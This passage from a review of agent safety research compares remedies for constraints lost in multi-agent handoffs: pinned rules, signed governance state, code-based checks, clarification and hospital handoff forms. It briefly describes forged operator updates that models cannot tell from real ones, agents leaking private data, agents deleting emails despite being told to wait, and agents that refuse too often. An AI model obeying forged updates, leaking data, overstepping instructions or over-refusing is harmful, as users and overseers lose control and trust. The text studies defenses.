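According to Chen, the forged update works because a model can't reliably tell a real operator from an imitation when both are text in the same conversation. A full solution would need a separate, trusted channel for changes. Ordinary blockers need this channel too, because someone has to be able to lift them. When the pharmacist confirms the kidney test, the program needs a trustworthy way to remove the pinned rule.

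Chen acknowledges that pinning works only for rules that a program can extract and quote. Each test task stated its rule in its own message, whereas the metformin limit is in a specialist's letter and the dye allergy is one entry in a long record. If a language model chooses what to pin, it may leave out the allergy for the same reason the summarizer did.

A pinned rule may also work less well in longer sessions, since repeating the instruction to wait did not prevent every deletion in the email experiment by Wang, Zhang and colleagues.

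### Constraints as signed state

Li and colleagues propose keeping constraints outside the conversation altogether. Each rule becomes a token with a digital signature:

token = Sign(number, hash of the rule's text, test, scope, priority, expiry, version)

The hash is a short fingerprint of the wording, and the test is a piece of code that returns true or false for a proposed action. A governance program stores the active tokens along with each agent's permissions, labels on sensitive data and a log of past decisions. Agents receive a signed reference to this state. Before any critical action, the program runs an admission check, here applied to the metformin order:

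1. The pharmacy agent proposes to dispense a product. It attaches its state reference, its permission and its evidence.
2. The program works out what the action would do, in this case which tablets the patient would get and at what dose.
3. It compares the agent's reference with the current state. If the hospital has added a rule since the handoff, the references differ and the check fails.
4. It confirms that the agent's permission is valid and covers these effects.
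5. It checks that no sensitive information would go where its label forbids.
6. It runs the test for every active rule, including the one that requires a confirmed kidney test.
7. It checks that the evidence supports the action.
8. If everything passes, the action goes ahead. Otherwise the program blocks it. In both cases it logs the decision and the reason.

Each log entry feeds into the hash of the next, so altering an old entry leaves a trace. In the published design, the state reference also covers the log, so it changes after every decision. Agents working in parallel would often hold an outdated reference and have to request a new one. Li and colleagues do not measure how much this would slow the agents down.

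They argue that any action that passes the check was permitted under the current rules, provided that four assumptions hold. Two are standard in cryptography: nobody can forge a signature or find two inputs with the same hash. The third is that every critical action goes through the check, which depends on careful engineering. The fourth is that each rule has a test that never passes an action that breaks the rule.

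Li and colleagues tried a reduced version on AgentLeak, a collection of 4,979 recorded runs in health care, finance, law and business. Their program went through the recordings and removed private information that an agent should not have disclosed. The figures show how often such information leaked:

| Condition | Final answer | Messages between agents | Shared memory | Any of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
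| No defense | 27.2% | 68.8% | 46.7% | 68.9% |
| Filter on the final answer | 2.9% | 68.8% | 46.7% | 68.8% |
| Check on every transfer | 2.9% | 3.3% | 2.7% | 5.7% |

Filtering the final answers made them look safe but did not change what the agents sent each other. Checking every transfer worked far better, but the results depended on the settings. In a further test, the strictest policy removed all forbidden information but also removed everything the final answer was allowed to contain. A better-tuned policy kept all the permitted information and leaked forbidden information in 1.7% of runs.

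The trial replayed old recordings, so no agent had to continue its work with information missing. The reduced version also left out the checks on delegated permissions. The trial tested whether secrets were kept from leaking, which is nearly the opposite of the metformin problem, where a dose limit has to reach the next agent. The results are fair evidence for checking internal messages, but they provide little evidence about whether signed state would keep a dose limit in force.

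### Rules without a reliable test

The fourth assumption is the hardest to satisfy because some rules, unlike "at most 1,000 mg a day", have no obvious test. Li and colleagues give the example "be careful with this data". They answer that a rule needs a test only if it determines whether a critical action may happen, and that other rules can go to a human.

Hong and colleagues classified 126 requirements and judged that ordinary code could enforce 93 of them (74%), nearly always with simple checks. It could enforce 42 of 51 requirements for customer-service agents and 17 of 18 for an in-car assistant, but only 34 of 57 for an agent that handles medical records. A language model wrote the medical rules because the original tasks had none, so the share for a real hospital's rules could be quite different.

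The rules that code could not enforce required a certain tone, no invented information, a set order of steps, or common sense. One such rule forbids offering compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it, and somebody has to judge what counts as asking. A developer could write code that blocks the compensation tool until the customer types the exact word "compensation", but that would enforce a different rule.

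Many rules are too vague to test. Hong and colleagues reviewed 80 benchmarks for agent safety and security and found that 61% gave the agent no safety rules and another 24% gave only general goals, such as refusing "anything unsafe".

Some tests have to rely on a model's judgment. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) gives the example of a rule that depends on whether an email contains personal information, which only a fallible judge can decide. Models often write the tests too. According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), existing systems typically use a language model to translate written rules into formal ones, without validating the result.

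An instruction can therefore lose force when a model translates it into a test. If the model turns "dispense nothing until a pharmacist has confirmed a new kidney test" into a check for whether any kidney result is on file, the governance program will sign the weaker rule and enforce it exactly. The hash of the original wording lets an auditor trace the test to its source sentence, but it doesn't show that the two mean the same thing.

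### Asking for clarification

*AgentAsk* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2025) adds a small model that reads every message between agents and decides whether to ask a question, whom to ask and what to ask. The model first learned to imitate a stronger model's questions. Reinforcement learning then rewarded it for questions that settled a problem and penalized it for asking frequently.

They tried it in four multi-agent systems on five benchmarks of mathematics, general knowledge and programming. Average scores rose by 3.3 to 3.5 percentage points. With GPT-5 asking the questions instead, they rose by 4.4 to 4.7 points. (The paper's summary credits AgentAsk with gains of up to 4.69%, but in the detailed results that figure belongs to GPT-5.)

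On one set of school mathematics problems, the small model added 8% to the running time and 4.9% to the cost, while GPT-5 added 29% and 34%. The gains on that set were smaller, at 1.6 points for AgentAsk and 1.8 for GPT-5.

A single question from AgentAsk settled 82.5% of the cases where a message lacked something and 75.4% of those where it contained a wrong value, but only 58.3% of those where two agents used the same term for different things. These rates count a question as successful if AgentAsk determined that no follow-up was needed, which doesn't show that the answer was right.

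None of the benchmarks involved a safety limit. A missing number usually makes a mathematics problem unsolvable, so it is much easier to spot than a missing allergy. A model is more likely to ask about a missing allergy if it can also see the hospital's notes.

*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a later design in which the agent rates how underspecified a request is before choosing an action. If the rating reaches 0.5, the agent must ask for clarification. The metformin note would probably get a low rating because its recommendation is clear.

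Questions also take up people's time. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, model several agents that share one person, who answers at most one question at a time. Each agent can search the records, ask, or work on other parts of its task. They prove that no ranking of questions based on each agent separately is always best, because every question delays the others. Their method weighs the agents' needs in pairs. In 864 simulated cases, it cut the total penalty for delays, searches and interruptions by an average of 18% to 31% compared with three common rules.

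For the pharmacy, this suggests looking up the kidney test first and asking the pharmacist only what the records can't answer. But the model assumes that each agent knows what it is missing and that every answer is correct.

### Structured handoffs between doctors

Hospitals have dealt with handoffs for much longer, because doctors pass on their patients at every change of shift. The I-PASS program gives these handoffs a fixed structure: illness severity, patient summary, action list, situation awareness and contingency plans, and synthesis by the receiver, in which the incoming doctor repeats the main points back. The program also includes training, observation by senior staff and a publicity campaign.

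*Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program* (2014) reports a trial at nine children's hospital programs in the United States and Canada, with 10,740 admissions. These are the rates per 100 admissions:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| All medical errors | 24.5 | 18.8 |
| Preventable harm | 4.7 | 3.3 |
| Harm that was not preventable | 3.0 | 2.8 |
| Medication errors | 12.0 | 11.1 |

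Errors fell by 23% and preventable harm by 30%, while the length of spoken handoffs barely changed (2.5 minutes per patient, up from 2.4). The small drop in medication errors could be due to chance, which is discouraging for the metformin case.

The trial had no control group and compared each hospital before and after the program, so other changes over that time may have affected the results. To limit this and other biases, the researchers matched the seasons and started the program at different times in different hospitals, and the doctors who classified the errors did not know which period each came from. The nurses who collected the reports did know. Harm that better handoffs could not have prevented hardly changed, which is evidence that the program caused the improvement. But because the hospitals introduced all parts of the program together, nobody can tell whether the fixed structure,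 the repetition or the training was responsible.

Handoffs improved at all nine sites, but errors fell significantly at only six. In *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention*, Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues (2022) similarly found that eight of nine elements of the written handoff were still better after 18 months, but readmissions did not change significantly. Improving the written handoff evidently doesn't guarantee better outcomes, though their study of 705 handoffs could easily have missed a modest effect.

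Doctors also drift back to old habits. *Addition of CORES to the I-PASS Handoff* calls maintaining compliance the program's most evident limitation, and cites a 2016 study in which an electronic form raised compliance from 73% to 96%. Agents have an advantage because software can require a complete form every time. But an agent that repeats a rule correctly may still not follow it, as with the round-trip checks in the theory section.

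### Costs, coverage and failures

| Remedy | Measured cost | What it covers | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restoring a blocker's four parts | None reported | Blockers that somebody can look up in the original | Nobody notices that the record is incomplete |
| Authorization prompt | None reported | The action the agent is about to take | The record stays damaged, and the agent may refuse too often |
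| Check in the tool's code | No loss of completed tasks | Rules with a precise test | The rule depends on judgment |
| Pinning | About 47 tokens per compaction | Rules that a program can quote | Forged updates, or a rule that nobody pinned |
| Signed state | Strict settings removed all permitted information | Rules with a sound test | The test is weaker than the rule |
| Clarification (AgentAsk) | 8% more time and 4.9% more money on one benchmark | Gaps that a model notices | The message looks complete |
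| I-PASS | No significant extra time per handoff, plus training | The topics on the form | Staff stop following it |

### The remedies and the prescription

No trial included a case like the metformin order, so the next table is a set of inferences from how each remedy works.

| Remedy | Tartrazine allergy | Tablet code | Kidney-test blocker | Origin of the dose limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restoring a blocker's four parts | No | No | Yes | No |
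| Authorization prompt | No | No | Probably | No |
| Check in the tool's code | If the tool has the allergy record | If the tool has the original order | Yes | No |
| Pinning | If somebody pins it | No | If the rule reaches the pharmacy | If the quotation names the specialist |
| Signed state | If a rule covers it | If a rule covers it | Yes, with a sound test | Partly |
| Clarification | Unlikely | Possibly | Possibly | Possibly |
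| I-PASS-style form | Yes, if the agent fills it in correctly | No | Probably | No |

The kidney-test blocker is the easiest to protect. If the dispensing tool looks up the pharmacist's confirmation itself, the wording of the note no longer matters. Pinning is less certain to work, because Chen tested it on one agent's own history, and the hospital's program would also have to send the pinned rule to the pharmacy.

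The allergy is harder because somebody first has to recognize that it matters. The I-PASS form has an advantage here because it includes allergies whether or not they seem relevant to the task. Signed state would need a rule about tartrazine, and the program could not work out what the patient would receive without a list of each tablet's ingredients.

Pinning can't prevent the error in the tablet code, because the summary kept the words "modified-release" and the mapping table later dropped them. The pharmacy agent might ask which tablet the doctor meant if it could see that one code covers four products. A check in the dispensing tool could also catch the error, but only if the order included the hospital's original code or wording.

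A signature on the dose limit shows only that the governance program issued the 1,000 mg rule and that nobody has changed it since. The signature would be just as valid if a hospital agent had guessed the figure, so the token also needs a link to the specialist's entry.
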